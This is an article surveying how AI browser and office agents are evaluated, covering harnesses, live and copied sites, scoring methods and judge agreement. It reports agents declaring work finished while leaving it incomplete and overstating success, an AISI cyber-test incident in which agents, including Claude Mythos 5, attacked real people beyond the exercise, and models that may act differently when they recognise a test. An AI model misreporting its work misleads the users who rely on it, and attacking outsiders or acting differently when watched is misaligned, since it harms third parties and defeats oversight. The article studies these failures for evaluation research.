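The evidence is better on whether agents stop at the right time. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents worked from screenshots alone, and a program then checked the saved files item by item. The instructions told each agent to finish once it believed the work was complete. Agents finished but lost points in 400 attempts. In 349 of these (87%), they reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation, so a user who relied on the closing message would have missed the problem.

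Most of the lost points came from misreading the screen. A static test could measure that skill by pairing a screenshot with a question, but it would not show whether an agent looks again before finishing, while it can still find the error. Repeating a whole task didn't help much. For four models, between 29% and 54% of the lost points were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt, much more than one would expect if the attempts were independent.

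### Where the best agents stand in late 2026

Scores on Online-Mind2Web have risen a lot since Operator's 61%. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.4% for an agent built on GPT-5.4 and 72.3% for Fara1.5-27B, the paper's own model, whose weights anyone can download. An automatic judge scored both agents. The same judge gave Operator 58.3%, which is a fairer figure for comparison than the 61%. The nine-billion-parameter version of Fara1.5, small enough for modest hardware, reached 63.4%.

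Those results date from spring 2026, and stronger models have come out since. On the office tasks, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%. Terra, Opus 5.5 and three other models lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Most of the points the leaders lost came from two tasks that involve following a drawn line, and the order of the top four depends on those two tasks. Artificial Analysis tried several ways of making the tasks harder, but none produced fair tasks that separated the best models on browser use. It considers other public browser benchmarks nearly saturated for frontier models too.

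So interactive tests can also become too easy to distinguish between the best agents. The results also weaken the argument that errors accumulate over many steps, at least for routine work. The best agents got nearly everything right on office tasks that each allowed more than 100 turns, so they must either make very few mistakes or fix most of them. Accumulating errors are now more of a concern for work that is much longer or less familiar than editing a spreadsheet.

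### What a model answers and what it does

Asking a model directly can also give a misleading picture of how it will behave. The clearest evidence comes from an accident in a test outside the browser. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing several models on a cybersecurity challenge set in a simulated network. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had turned off some safety filters to see what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 by its model Claude Mythos 5.

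In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to attack the maintainer of a real software project, who had nothing to do with the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the run, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. If this was an honest mistake, evidence that they were real should have made the model stop. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in a simulation without internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they let the model continue its task, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the rules.

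With about four additions, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and against the rules. But it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also explicitly told it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

A static safety test would consist of questions much like the ones the researchers asked, and Mythos 5 would usually have passed it if given enough information. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. But the size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

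Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the models' safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. A simpler explanation is that the question itself brings up the subject of harm, which an agent working on a task may never consider. Among the runs in which a model attacked, between 11% and 57% included any explicit reasoning about harm, depending on the model. The two explanations call for different remedies, but under either one, a model's good answers are weak evidence that it will act well.

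This finding comes from an unusual task that called for hacking, so we can't infer from it how often an agent would ignore its own judgement in an ordinary task such as booking a hotel. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it so often recognised the simulation, and they think Claude Opus 5.5 may have attacked less than earlier models partly because it suspected they were testing its behaviour. Watching an agent act is more informative than asking it questions, but only if it would act the same way when it believes the consequences are real.

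### Whether agents need the browser at all

One objection to browser tests is that agents may soon stop using web pages. Many services have a programming interface, which lets software send requests and receive data directly, and an agent that can write code may edit a file without opening it on screen. Artificial Analysis also ran its office tasks with code tools instead of the browser, and the top models scored two to three points higher and cost much less. An attempt by Terra cost 8.7 cents instead of 17, and one by Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 instead of $2.90. On longer banking tasks, code tools cut Terra's costs by about 80%.

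This is a good reason not to assume that a browser test represents all of an agent's work. The case for interactive testing still holds, because an agent that writes code also acts over many steps and can overwrite the wrong file or report unfinished work as done. The AISI incident had nothing to do with clicking on pages. It makes sense to test an agent with the tools it will have in use. For many websites that still means the browser, because outsiders have no other way to access them.

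### Cost, variation and harm

Interactive tests are also expensive. Running Opus 5.5 once through the 52 office tasks costs about $150, or $2.90 per attempt, though the cost also depends on the harness. High costs keep tests small, which makes their results less precise. With 300 tasks, Operator's score of 61.3% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points in either direction, so its five-point lead over Claude 3.7 may be due to chance.

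Repeated runs also give different results. Live sites change from day to day, so Awadallah and colleagues updated tasks that had gone out of date, ran each of their models three times and reported the average. Changes to the sites are a nuisance, but some of the variation comes from the agent and is worth knowing about. If an agent books the right train on three days out of five, a tester who runs it once will see a success or a failure, but not how often it succeeds.

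The AISI incident also shows that a test with real access can affect people who never agreed to take part. Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic. Awadallah and colleagues had their GPT-5.4 agent avoid irreversible actions, such as creating accounts, on real websites, and built copies of sites where agents could practise these actions safely. Static questions carry none of these risks, which is another reason to follow Xuan and colleagues' advice not to make every test interactive.

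### Whether a static score can predict the interactive one

If static scores predicted interactive results well enough, testers could avoid most of the trouble of running interactive tests. There is some reason to expect a connection, since even tests of separate abilities tend to rank models similarly. Measuring its strength requires scores for many models on both kinds of test.

Awadallah and colleagues report static and interactive scores for two generations of their own model. Fara1.5-9B scored 18.1 points higher than its predecessor, Fara-7B, on ScreenSpot-Pro, a static test of finding the right element in a screenshot, and 29.3 points higher on Online-Mind2Web, an interactive test. These gains are consistent with static scores predicting interactive ones, but two models are far too few to establish a correlation. The new model's training also included both screenshot exercises and complete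 web tasks, so the two gains could have separate causes.

Their results do allow a comparison of two interactive tests, because ten of the agents they list have scores on both WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. The two rankings are very similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean the same order). This is partly because some of the agents are related. Four are Fara models, and a fifth generated training data for three of those. The scores differ widely between the two tests. An agent built on GPT-5 got 90.6% on WebVoyager and 57.7% on Online-Mind2Web, and an open model called MolmoWeb got 78.2% and 35.3%.

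With a high correlation, someone could therefore rely on the ranking to choose between two agents, but not to decide whether an agent can work without supervision. That decision depends on how often the agent fails, which WebVoyager would have greatly understated. Moving from a static test to an interactive one is a bigger change, so this kind of error could be larger.

Even within a single interactive benchmark, success at one part of a task may not predict success at the whole. Dong and colleagues tested separately whether agents could reach the right page and whether they could also find and report the information the user wanted. Reaching the right page was a poor guide to completing the whole task.

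A static test is probably most useful for ruling agents out. A model that can't find the "Submit" button in a screenshot will not do well with real forms, and a tester can learn that for a few cents. But finding the button in a screenshot doesn't show that the model will press it after filling in a long form.

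## What the agent is shown and how its actions reach the page

An agent can have the ability a task is meant to test and still fail because of how its harness shows the page or carries out its clicks. *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada et al., 2026) describes a flight-booking task in which a privacy notice covers the page. Qwen3-VL-32B attempted the task once from screenshots and once from a text outline of the page. With screenshots, it recognised the notice but kept clicking in the wrong places until it ran out of steps. With the outline, it didn't realise that the notice blocked everything else, and it tried to use the booking form underneath. Both attempts count as failures, but neither shows whether the model can choose the right flight.

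Every way of showing a page or acting on it prevents some errors and allows others.

| What the harness uses | Errors it prevents | Errors it allows | Shortcuts it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot only | Relying on things a person couldn't see | Misread text, overlooked buttons | Few, if the agent has no other access to the page |
| Page code or outline as text | Misread labels | Missing that one element covers another | Hidden answers, descriptive file names, questions not yet on screen |
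| Screenshot and text | Many errors of either format alone | Mistakes from a longer input | The same as for text |
| Screen coordinates | Choosing an element that isn't there | Clicks that miss | None of its own |
| Numbered elements | Clicks that miss | Wrong numbers, attempts to click covered elements | A list of everything that responds to a click |

### Page code, outlines and screenshots

*TimeWarp* (2026) shows the same Wikipedia home page in three formats. In the page's code (HTML), a link is a tag with an address. In the accessibility tree, it is a line such as `[8] link 'Home', clickable, visible`. In the screenshot, it is just a word on the page.

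Screenshots are closest to what a person sees, and they work almost everywhere. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test that covers desktop, phone and web tasks, uses only screenshots for its main results because not every application supplies a clean outline of its contents. But the model then has to read small text and work out exactly where to click.

Text removes the reading problem but makes the input longer. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) compared formats on 330 office tasks. With GPT-5.1, the input averaged about 6,700 tokens (pieces of words) per step with the accessibility tree and 56,700 with the HTML. The better format depended on the model, although many developers prefer the shorter one. GPT-5.1 completed 55.8% of the tasks with the tree and 73.3% with the HTML, while the much smaller gpt-oss-20b completed 46.4% with the tree and 27.6% with the HTML. A tester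 would therefore find a gap between the two models of about nine percentage points with the tree and 46 with the HTML.

The error messages from Playwright suggest why. The HTML in this study included the stacking order of elements, and the stronger models made fewer attempts to click on covered elements. With the longer input, gpt-oss-20b more often named elements that didn't exist. Across tasks, HTML helped mainly with filtering and sorting lists and reading charts, but it tended to hurt on forms and catalogue orders. Adding a screenshot to the tree made less difference; GPT-5.1 gained 3.9 points.

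### Clicking by position or by number

When the agent clicks by screen coordinates, a small error may put the click on the wrong button. Numbered elements remove this problem because the harness looks up the position. They also show the agent which parts of the page respond to a click. This hardly matters when the task is to fill in a form, but if the task is to find the one odd symbol in a crowded picture and only that symbol is clickable, the list of elements reveals the answer.

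Page code can contain worse leaks. A quiz page may store the correct option in a hidden field, load the next question before showing it, or name an image file "red-triangle". Takeshita and colleagues point out that elements hidden from view can also remain in the accessibility tree. An agent may use such clues without trying to cheat, since nothing in its input distinguishes them from the rest of the page. Test designers can prevent this by filtering the text, keeping the answers on the server, or giving the agent only screenshots and no tool for inspecting the page's code.

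A harness can also do part of the agent's task. Takeshita and colleagues wrote rules that find pop-ups, partly by looking for words such as "cookie" and "accept", and list them separately from the background. The rules also remove duplicates and group the remaining elements by region. On 358 computer tasks, the success rate was 7.0% with screenshots, 15.6% with the plain outline and 20.7% with the reorganised outline. This is an improvement for someone building a product, but in a test of whether an agent notices what is blocking its way, the harness would already have identified the pop-up.

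### Numbered choices in place of blocks

ChildAgentEval, a set of web tasks modelled on an intelligence test for children, has two modes. In the first, the agent works from images only. In the second, Shen and colleagues add an accessibility tree that lists the visible interactive elements with their roles and positions. They filter out hidden states, answer keys and data from the server. In both modes, the agent has to act through the browser and can't send its answer directly to the tester.

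The main runs use the second mode because Shen and colleagues want failures to reflect weak reasoning rather than misplaced clicks. That makes sense for a reasoning test, but they report scores only for this mode, so we don't know how much the element list affects scores or whether it helps some models more than others.

The web version of Block Design differs more from the original. In the original kind of task, a child arranges red and white blocks to copy a pattern, while in the web version the agent selects numbered labels.

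I would expect the two versions to overlap only in part.

The numbered version keeps the central spatial problem of dividing the pattern into squares and deciding which block belongs in each. But the agent doesn't handle the blocks, so it can't compare a half-built copy with the pattern and turn a block that looks wrong. It also has to match each number to a block, which children don't have to do. The result is closer to a spatial puzzle with written answers than to a construction task, which is a reason for caution when comparing agents with children who handled real blocks.

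Even so, every model earned only 0% to 15% of the available points at every age it was asked to imitate. Shen and colleagues say the on-screen numbers ensure that errors reflect reasoning and not trouble locating things on the screen. That claim is too strong, because a model could also fail by misreading a half-red block as a plain red one. One could check this by giving the model the same pattern as a written grid. If its score rose sharply, the main problem would be seeing the pattern. Otherwise, it would be working out the arrangement.

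### What happened when the screenshots were removed

Fernandez and colleagues tested whether agents in CogArena, their set of ten behavioural experiments, use what they see. They ran the agents with Browser-Use, an open-source program that normally gives the model a screenshot and a text list of the elements it can click or type in. They repeated four experiments with only the text list. Two of these, on moving dots and picture recognition, use images that the text doesn't describe. The other two, on phishing emails and moral dilemmas, consist of text. If agents needed the screenshots mainly to see the test material, scores should have fallen sharply on the two image experiments and changed little on the two text ones.

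Scores fell on all four tasks, by 53% of the original score for the moving dots, 43% for picture recognition, 49% for phishing emails and 31% for the moral dilemmas. The drop on the moral dilemmas was not statistically significant.

The agents clearly depended on the screenshots, but the results don't show that they used them to read the test material. Fernandez and colleagues think it more likely that the screenshots helped agents find their way around the interface, for example by showing which screen they were on. The picture recognition results support this view. Even with screenshots, none of the 27 sessions with enough data to test was reliably more accurate than chance, so removing the screenshots could not have lowered recognition accuracy much. The overall score also gives credit for finishing the experiment, and an agent that loses its place may not finish.

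The check also does not show how well these models could work from text, because Browser-Use still supplied its usual text, and a harness designed for agents without vision might describe the page more fully.

### Moving dots in a still picture

The moving-dot experiment shows how a harness can withhold the information that a task depends on. For two seconds, 200 dots move on the screen. Some of them all move in one direction, three pixels per frame, while the others move at random. The participant has to report the shared direction, which is easier when more of the dots follow it. If *x*ᵢ(*t*) is the position of dot *i* in frame *t*, then

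*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *x*ᵢ(*t*) + 3*d* for dots that move together

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *x*ᵢ(*t*) + *r*ᵢ for the others

where *d* is the shared direction and *r*ᵢ is a random movement. The direction appears only in the difference between two frames. A single frame gives the positions, and these look like the same random scatter whether the dots are moving left or right. Browser-Use supplies one screenshot per step, and a step lasts far longer than a frame. A low score therefore says nothing about whether the model can perceive motion. Testing that would take a harness that records video or several screenshots per second, which CogArena permits.

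The high scores are harder to explain. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right direction more often than chance in nine of its ten sessions, while the other three models in the main comparison never did. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran only once, did better still. Its overall score of 71.8 combines completion (1.0), accuracy (*A*) and similarity to human patterns (0.5):

71.8 = 100 × (0.15 × 1.0 + 0.35 × *A* + 0.50 × 0.5)

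This gives *A* ≈ 0.91, on a scale where 0.5 matches the average person in the original study. Fernandez and colleagues don't explain these results. If a still picture contains no direction, the agents must have had another source of information, perhaps a clue in the page's text or more than one screenshot of the same trial. The session logs might show what it was.

Fernandez and colleagues excluded two further models, GLM-4.6V and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, instead of recording zeros, because Browser-Use rejected the format of their actions at the first screen that required a response. Excluding them seems right, because UI-TARS-1.5-7B can operate web pages through other software. It completed 34% of the 152 tasks in *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) when run with an adapter made for it.

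### The same model in different harnesses

A harness's effect is clearest when the model and tasks stay the same. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran Online-Mind2Web's 300 live tasks with two harnesses, Browser-Use and SeeAct, which works from screenshots. In two runs they highlight, GPT-5 in SeeAct completed 42.3% of the tasks for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use completed 40.0% for $1,577.

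Those runs differ in both model and harness, so they can't show which caused the difference in cost. The leaderboard's pages on *SeeAct* and *Browser-Use* allow a fairer comparison.

| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3%, $171 | 32.0%, $736 |
| o3 | 39.0%, $259 | 29.0%, $372 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7%, $246 | 40.0%, $1,577 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3%, $271 | 36.3%, $237 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3%, $292 | 38.3%, $926 |

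GPT-5 scores 14 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SeeAct but six points lower with Browser-Use. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's models do better with SeeAct and Claude models with Browser-Use, although GPT-4.1 is an exception. Each pairing of model and harness was run only once, and with 300 tasks a gap of less than about eight points could be due to chance. The results for GPT-5, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are therefore good evidence of a harness effect, while the other two are weak evidence.

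The costs need more caution. According to a notice of 5 October 2026 on the leaderboard, *Online Mind2Web*, a logging error doubled the reported costs of some runs but not others, and the figures have not yet changed. The ninefold difference in cost between the two highlighted runs could therefore really be between about fivefold and 18-fold. Claude Sonnet 4 would still cost at least three times as much in Browser-Use as in SeeAct. The accuracy figures are also out of date, since Steel.dev, a company that tracks agent benchmarks, now lists a top score of 97.0% on the same test.

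A harness's instructions can contradict the benchmark's. Kapoor and colleagues describe this problem with AssistantBench, where agents are supposed to return a blank answer if they can't find the information. The harness's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models therefore explained why they were not answering, and the scorer counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

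### Changing the model, the harness or the page

WebPageBench makes these comparisons on six Russian-language imitation websites, where a program checks each task against a log of what happened on the page. Qwen3.8-27B completed between 74% and 76% of the tasks in three harnesses that supplied both an element list and a screenshot, but 48% with screenshots alone. The prompts also differed, but the first three results are so close that the element list probably accounts for most of the gap.

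Prompts can matter a great deal for other models. In Emelyanov and colleagues' setup, OpenManus operates the page through Browser-Use but has its own prompts. OpenHands is a separate system that gives the model only text.

| Model | Browser-Use | OpenManus | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.1% | 82.2% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4% | 59.2% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.9% | 71.1% | 45.4% |

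Switching from Browser-Use to OpenManus raised Gemini's score by 11 points and lowered Luna's by the same amount. DeepSeek scored highest in Browser-Use, even though it received no screenshots. Gemini scored highest in OpenManus, and Luna in OpenHands. The harness also affected how often a model overstated its success. Luna reported finishing every task in OpenManus but completed 59%, while in OpenHands it reported finishing 64% and completed 63%.

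WebPageBench can also keep the model and harness fixed and change one control on the page. The agent might have to type a date in one version and pick it from a calendar in another, with the same request and the same conditions for success. For each control, the effect would be

Δ = success rate on the original tasks − success rate on the altered copies

A large difference would show that the agent's success depends on the control, although the cause could be the layout or the number of clicks. Emelyanov and colleagues built 87 altered copies of 25 tasks, but their published results combine the copies with the originals, so the size of this effect is unknown. The copies also make the 152 tasks less independent, and each pairing ran only once, so small differences between harnesses are weak evidence that one is better.

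### How far the effect extends

Evidence from programming suggests that harnesses sometimes matter much less. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The harness had more effect on token use, with Kimi K3 using twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) adds that researchers should compare any difference in results between harnesses with the difference between two runs of the same harness, which few studies have done.

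Other coding results show larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores of 45.9% and 55.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same benchmark in two harnesses. Browser tests may still be more sensitive to the harness, because coding harnesses mostly pass on the same text, such as files and error messages, whereas a browser harness determines whether the model gets a picture of the page, an outline or both, and whether it has to specify where on the screen to click.

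A browser score therefore measures a model and its harness together. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, interprets recent WebArena scores above 70% this way because the systems that achieved them combine strong models with specialised software for searching, remembering and locating elements. Testing every model in the same harness makes a comparison tidier but may favour the models that suit that harness. Someone choosing a model to build on would learn more from repeated runs in several harnesses, while someone buying a finished agent should test it with the harness it comes with.

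## Live sites, copied sites and deciding whether the agent succeeded

OpenAI reported that its Operator agent completed 87% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a test on live websites. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) reported 68.6% on a revised version of the same test. Readers need to know where the agent worked and how the testers judged success before comparing such figures.

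### Realism, repeatability and scale

*WebForge* describes the choice of environment as a trade-off between realism, consistency and the number of tasks. Live websites are realistic, but their content changes, so the same task may be easier one week than the next. Copies that testers host themselves, such as WebArena's, stay the same, but they usually lack the pop-ups, cookie notices and slow connections of the real web. Both kinds take a lot of manual work, which limits the number of tasks.

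| Environment | Realism | Repeatability | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live sites | High, though most tests avoid logins and purchases | Poor | Many sites, but people have to keep updating the tasks |
| Self-hosted copies | Good for the copied parts, but often too tidy | Good, if testers reset the site before each run | Low, because each site takes much manual work |
| Generated pages | Uncertain | Good | High |

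*WebForge* uses AI agents to build the test sites. One agent plans a task and its solution, and a second builds the pages with real product data and images. A third adds pop-ups and delays, and a fourth replays the solution in a browser to check that it works. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed this check. Each site is a folder of files that runs without a server, so other researchers can easily repeat the test.

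*WebForge* presents this as a way out of the whole trade-off, but its argument is weakest on realism. Replaying a solution shows that a task is possible, but not that the site behaves like one people use. Models may also build pages that are unusually easy for other models to process. Because there is no server, the agent's browser downloads everything, including the data needed to work out the answer. The pipeline encrypts this data and obscures the code, but an agent that can inspect the files might still decode them.

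To make each training site for their Fara1.5 models, Awadallah and colleagues gave a coding agent recordings of people using a real service, had it build a copy with its own database, and corrected the copy over three to five rounds of human review. This produced only six sites, but each one reproduces behaviour recorded on a real service.

### How live tests decay

Tasks on live sites expire. *WebForge* cites a finding that 12% of a sample of Mind2Web tasks had stopped working within a year, and Xue and colleagues later put the share at nearly half.

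Akkil and colleagues had two people check all 643 WebVoyager tasks. More than 75 contained fixed dates, such as a request for a hotel in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024. Testers have usually moved such dates forward, but choosing a later date can make a task longer, because on some calendars the agent has to click once for every month. Results also depend on where and when the agent runs. The sports site ESPN may leave ice hockey off its home page in some countries, and the correct answer to a search for locksmiths that are "open now" depends on the time of day.

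Many sites also try to keep programs out. Amazon and the Cambridge Dictionary sometimes show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to distinguish people from software. Some earlier WebVoyager studies counted this as a failure by the agent, and most didn't report how they handled it.

Developers have also changed the test in different ways. The makers of Browser-Use removed 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues think many were just difficult. Another company, Skyvern, changed a request for a five-star biscuit recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find. The Browser-Use team also had people recheck the runs that its automatic scorer had marked as failed or unknown, but not those marked as successful, so rechecking could raise the score but not lower it.

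Emergence WebVoyager tests agents on live websites under fixed rules. Each of its 535 tasks names the website to use, and a script sets the dates a fixed number of days ahead. Akkil and colleagues, who developed it, recommend running the agent from a US IP address. A person may solve a CAPTCHA for the agent, and testers may repeat a run only if something outside the agent caused the failure. Two researchers judge each run against written criteria, and they agreed 95.9% of the time. Under these rules, OpenAI's Operator completed every task on Apple's website but only 35% of those on Booking.com.

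The two Operator scores come from different tests, so the 18-point gap between them doesn't show how much OpenAI's procedure inflated its result. OpenAI had dropped an unknown number of tasks. Akkil and colleagues had also substituted harder questions for the ones that a model could answer from memory or with a quick search, which made up about 15% of the original test. Only Akkil and colleagues' version has published rules that another team could follow.

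For live sites, Awadallah and colleagues also update old tasks, average three runs and use a hosted browser service that websites block less often. If a site still blocks a task, they run it again without the service. When a model stops to ask the user a question, the software sends a standard reply telling it to continue without inventing information or taking an irreversible step.

Both protocols treat blocking as something that isn't the agent's fault, which makes sense for measuring how well an agent can use a website. But someone deciding whether to rely on an agent for the weekly shopping should count blocked attempts as failures, because a blocked agent doesn't get the shopping done.

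### Changing a copied site on purpose

Testers who control a site can add disruptions found on the real web one at a time. They can then estimate the effect of each from the drop in the agent's success rate, as with WebPageBench's altered controls.

*TimeWarp* tests agents on the same 231 goals in six versions of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, with each version imitating a different era of web design. Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small open model, worked from screenshots with numbered elements and completed 2.6% of the tasks in its worst version and 21.4% in its best. With the accessibility tree, the range was only 19.4% to 27.5%, probably because old and new pages differ more in their looks than in their structure. People completed about 97% in every version. Results from such a weak model are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026, but they show that its measured success rate with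 screenshots could differ eightfold depending on which design a test used.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, built ten sites with 149 tasks and ran each task in one normal and six disturbed settings. They scored agents by the share of checkpoints passed. The best model, o4-mini, passed 61.4% on the normal sites and 50.3% when pop-ups interrupted it. Its score fell to 33.7% when some buttons needed a double click, with no explanation on the page. Adding an explanation raised the score only to 38.3%, so discovering the rule was not the main difficulty. People passed every checkpoint in all seven settings. Few real websites require double clicks, though, so the drop in the double-click setting is better evidence about adapting to surprises than about everyday reliability.

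The largest of these comparisons, BreakingWeb, contains 519 pairs of tasks on seven sites (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*). In the changed version of each pair, the agent might meet a temporary server error, a misleading duplicate record, or a "Saved" message for a change that the server never stored. The researchers included a fault only if a competent user could notice it and work around it.

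Six agents, using models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, lost 22.9 percentage points on average. They failed about half of the tasks they had completed on the normal sites. In 75% of the failures that the researchers classified, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. Allowing more steps would not have helped in those cases, because the agents had stopped by themselves, but checking the record again before stopping might have helped.

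People attempted 140 of the tasks. They lost 10.0 points on their first try and 5.7 when they immediately repeated the same task. Yin and colleagues use the second figure to conclude that the faults hurt agents three to five times as much as people. The first figure seems fairer, since the agents carried no memory from one run to the next. By that measure, the average agent still lost a little over twice as much as people did.

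These results show that an agent's success on a clean copy of a website may depend on nothing going wrong. We can't infer from them how often agents fail in ordinary use, because false confirmations made up 16% of the runs with faults and are presumably far less common on real websites.

### Four ways to score a run

The simplest scorer compares the agent's closing message with a stored answer. This works reasonably well when the task is to find a fact, but exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently, and searching for the stored answer anywhere in the message accepts some wrong answers. If the stored answer is "refundable", the message "not refundable" passes, and so does a list of every possible answer. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn of both problems in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, part of *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*.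 According to *Surfer 2* (2025), a developer's description of its own commercial web agent, WebArena uses the looser rule for 176 tasks and exact matching for 45.

A second method ignores the message and checks the site's database. In BreakingWeb, each task has a list of changes that the agent must make and a list of records that it must leave alone. If *C* is the set of changes that the agent made, *R* the required changes and *F* the forbidden ones, then

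pass = 1 if *R* ⊆ *C* and *C* ∩ *F* = ∅, and 0 otherwise

If the task is to mark five unread invoice emails as read, an agent fails if it marks only four of them or if it also marks another message. The order of the clicks doesn't matter. But the tester has to foresee every acceptable result and needs access to the site's database to check the result, which the owners of live sites don't normally give.

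Awadallah and colleagues combine this method with a model. A program lists every database row that changed, and the model decides whether those changes match the task. They report that this produces fewer errors than having a model judge the whole run from screenshots.

The third method uses a log of events. In WebPageBench, the set of imitation Russian websites, the page records each meaningful event, such as the choice of a city or a ticket type. Emelyanov and colleagues define success as a list of events that must appear in the log, with 521 such conditions across their 152 tasks. The task of buying a rail ticket has seven conditions: the departure city, the destination, the date, the train, the tariff, adding the ticket to the basket, and a successful payment. An agent that picks the wrong tariff but meets the other six scores zero, but the log shows the developer which step went wrong.

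Checking the log can also miss mistakes. The conditions can be met in any order, and any matching event satisfies most of them, even if the agent later reverses the action. Only quantities, such as the number of items in the basket, depend on the last event.

Finally, a person or a model can read the trajectory and judge whether the agent succeeded. This is often the only practical choice on live sites, where the tester can't see the database or an event log. It also works for tasks with many acceptable results. A model is faster and cheaper than a person, but it makes mistakes that someone has to measure.

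### One ticket, four verdicts

The four scorers can give different results for the same purchase. Suppose an agent has to buy one economy ticket from Moscow to St Petersburg, on a site that keeps an order database and an event log. The answer check searches the closing message for the word "paid". The database check requires one paid economy order and no other changes. The event check uses the seven conditions above, and a judge model reads the screenshots. The four runs below are invented, and the judge's verdicts are guesses.

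| What happens | Ticket bought? | Answer check | Database check | Event check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent buys the right ticket and writes "You're booked" | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The page confirms the payment, but the server stores no order; the agent writes "paid" | No | Pass | Fail | Pass | Probably pass |
| The agent selects economy, switches to business and writes "paid" | No | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail, if it notices the switch |
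| The agent orders the right ticket by sending data straight to the server and writes "paid" | Yes | Pass | Pass | Fail | Unclear |

The second run resembles a case in BreakingWeb. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on an imitation of Amazon, received a false confirmation and finished without checking the order's status. A judge that sees only what the agent saw may make the same mistake. WebPageBench's event log misses the problem in the second run because the page writes the events. The log would catch it if the server wrote the payment event after storing the order.

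The fourth run also resembles a real case. WebArena Verified, a 2025 revision of WebArena, checks some tasks by looking for particular requests from the browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent system, Baya, that can create a requested forum post without sending the request that the check expects. The agent would then fail even though the post exists. That verdict is wrong if the test is meant to measure whether the agent gets the job done, but defensible if it is meant to measure how well the agent operates web pages, since the agent avoided the page.

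The database check gives the right result in all four rows, but only because its list of conditions is complete in this example. If the check had required only that a paid economy order exist, an agent that accidentally bought two tickets would have passed.

### How often judges agree with people

The most quoted figure for how often a model judge agrees with people comes from *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025). Participants submitted a task, watched two agents attempt it and voted for the better one or a tie. On 25 of these tasks, GPT-4o agreed with the original voter 68% of the time and o4-mini 58%. *WebForge* cites the 68% as a sign that automatic judging is unreliable.

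But people didn't agree much more often. When Anupam and colleagues asked new volunteers about the same tasks, the majority matched the original vote only 63.2% of the time. Most of the disagreement was over when to call a tie, and with ties removed, the new majority matched the original vote every time. GPT-4o also did better, at 79%, when it read only the text record, without the animation of the run. With 25 tasks, each of these figures could easily be off by 15 points or more. They also measure agreement on which agent did better, which is a vaguer question than whether a ticket exists.

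Akkil and colleagues cite disagreement of 20% to 40% between people and the automatic scorers used in WebVoyager studies. In their own study, two human judges agreed 95.9% of the time, which suggests that much of the difficulty of judging success disappears when the tasks are clear and the criteria are written down. A better model might not have helped with a task that asks for a "high-rated" recipe without specifying what rating counts as high.

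In *TimeWarp*, a more recent GPT-5.1 judge agreed with simple rule-based checks 99.87% of the time. This high agreement partly reflects the runs used, which came from a strong agent that almost always succeeded. The judge accepted 757 of that agent's 768 training runs, so a program that passed every run would have agreed with the judge 98.6% of the time. The comparison was also between two automatic scorers, which could share a mistake.

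Failed runs are harder to judge. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model independently review 150 runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. The models disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure in 74 of them. Choosing among nine types of failure is difficult, so the models must have disagreed less often about success alone. Still, the researchers needed two groups of people to settle these cases.

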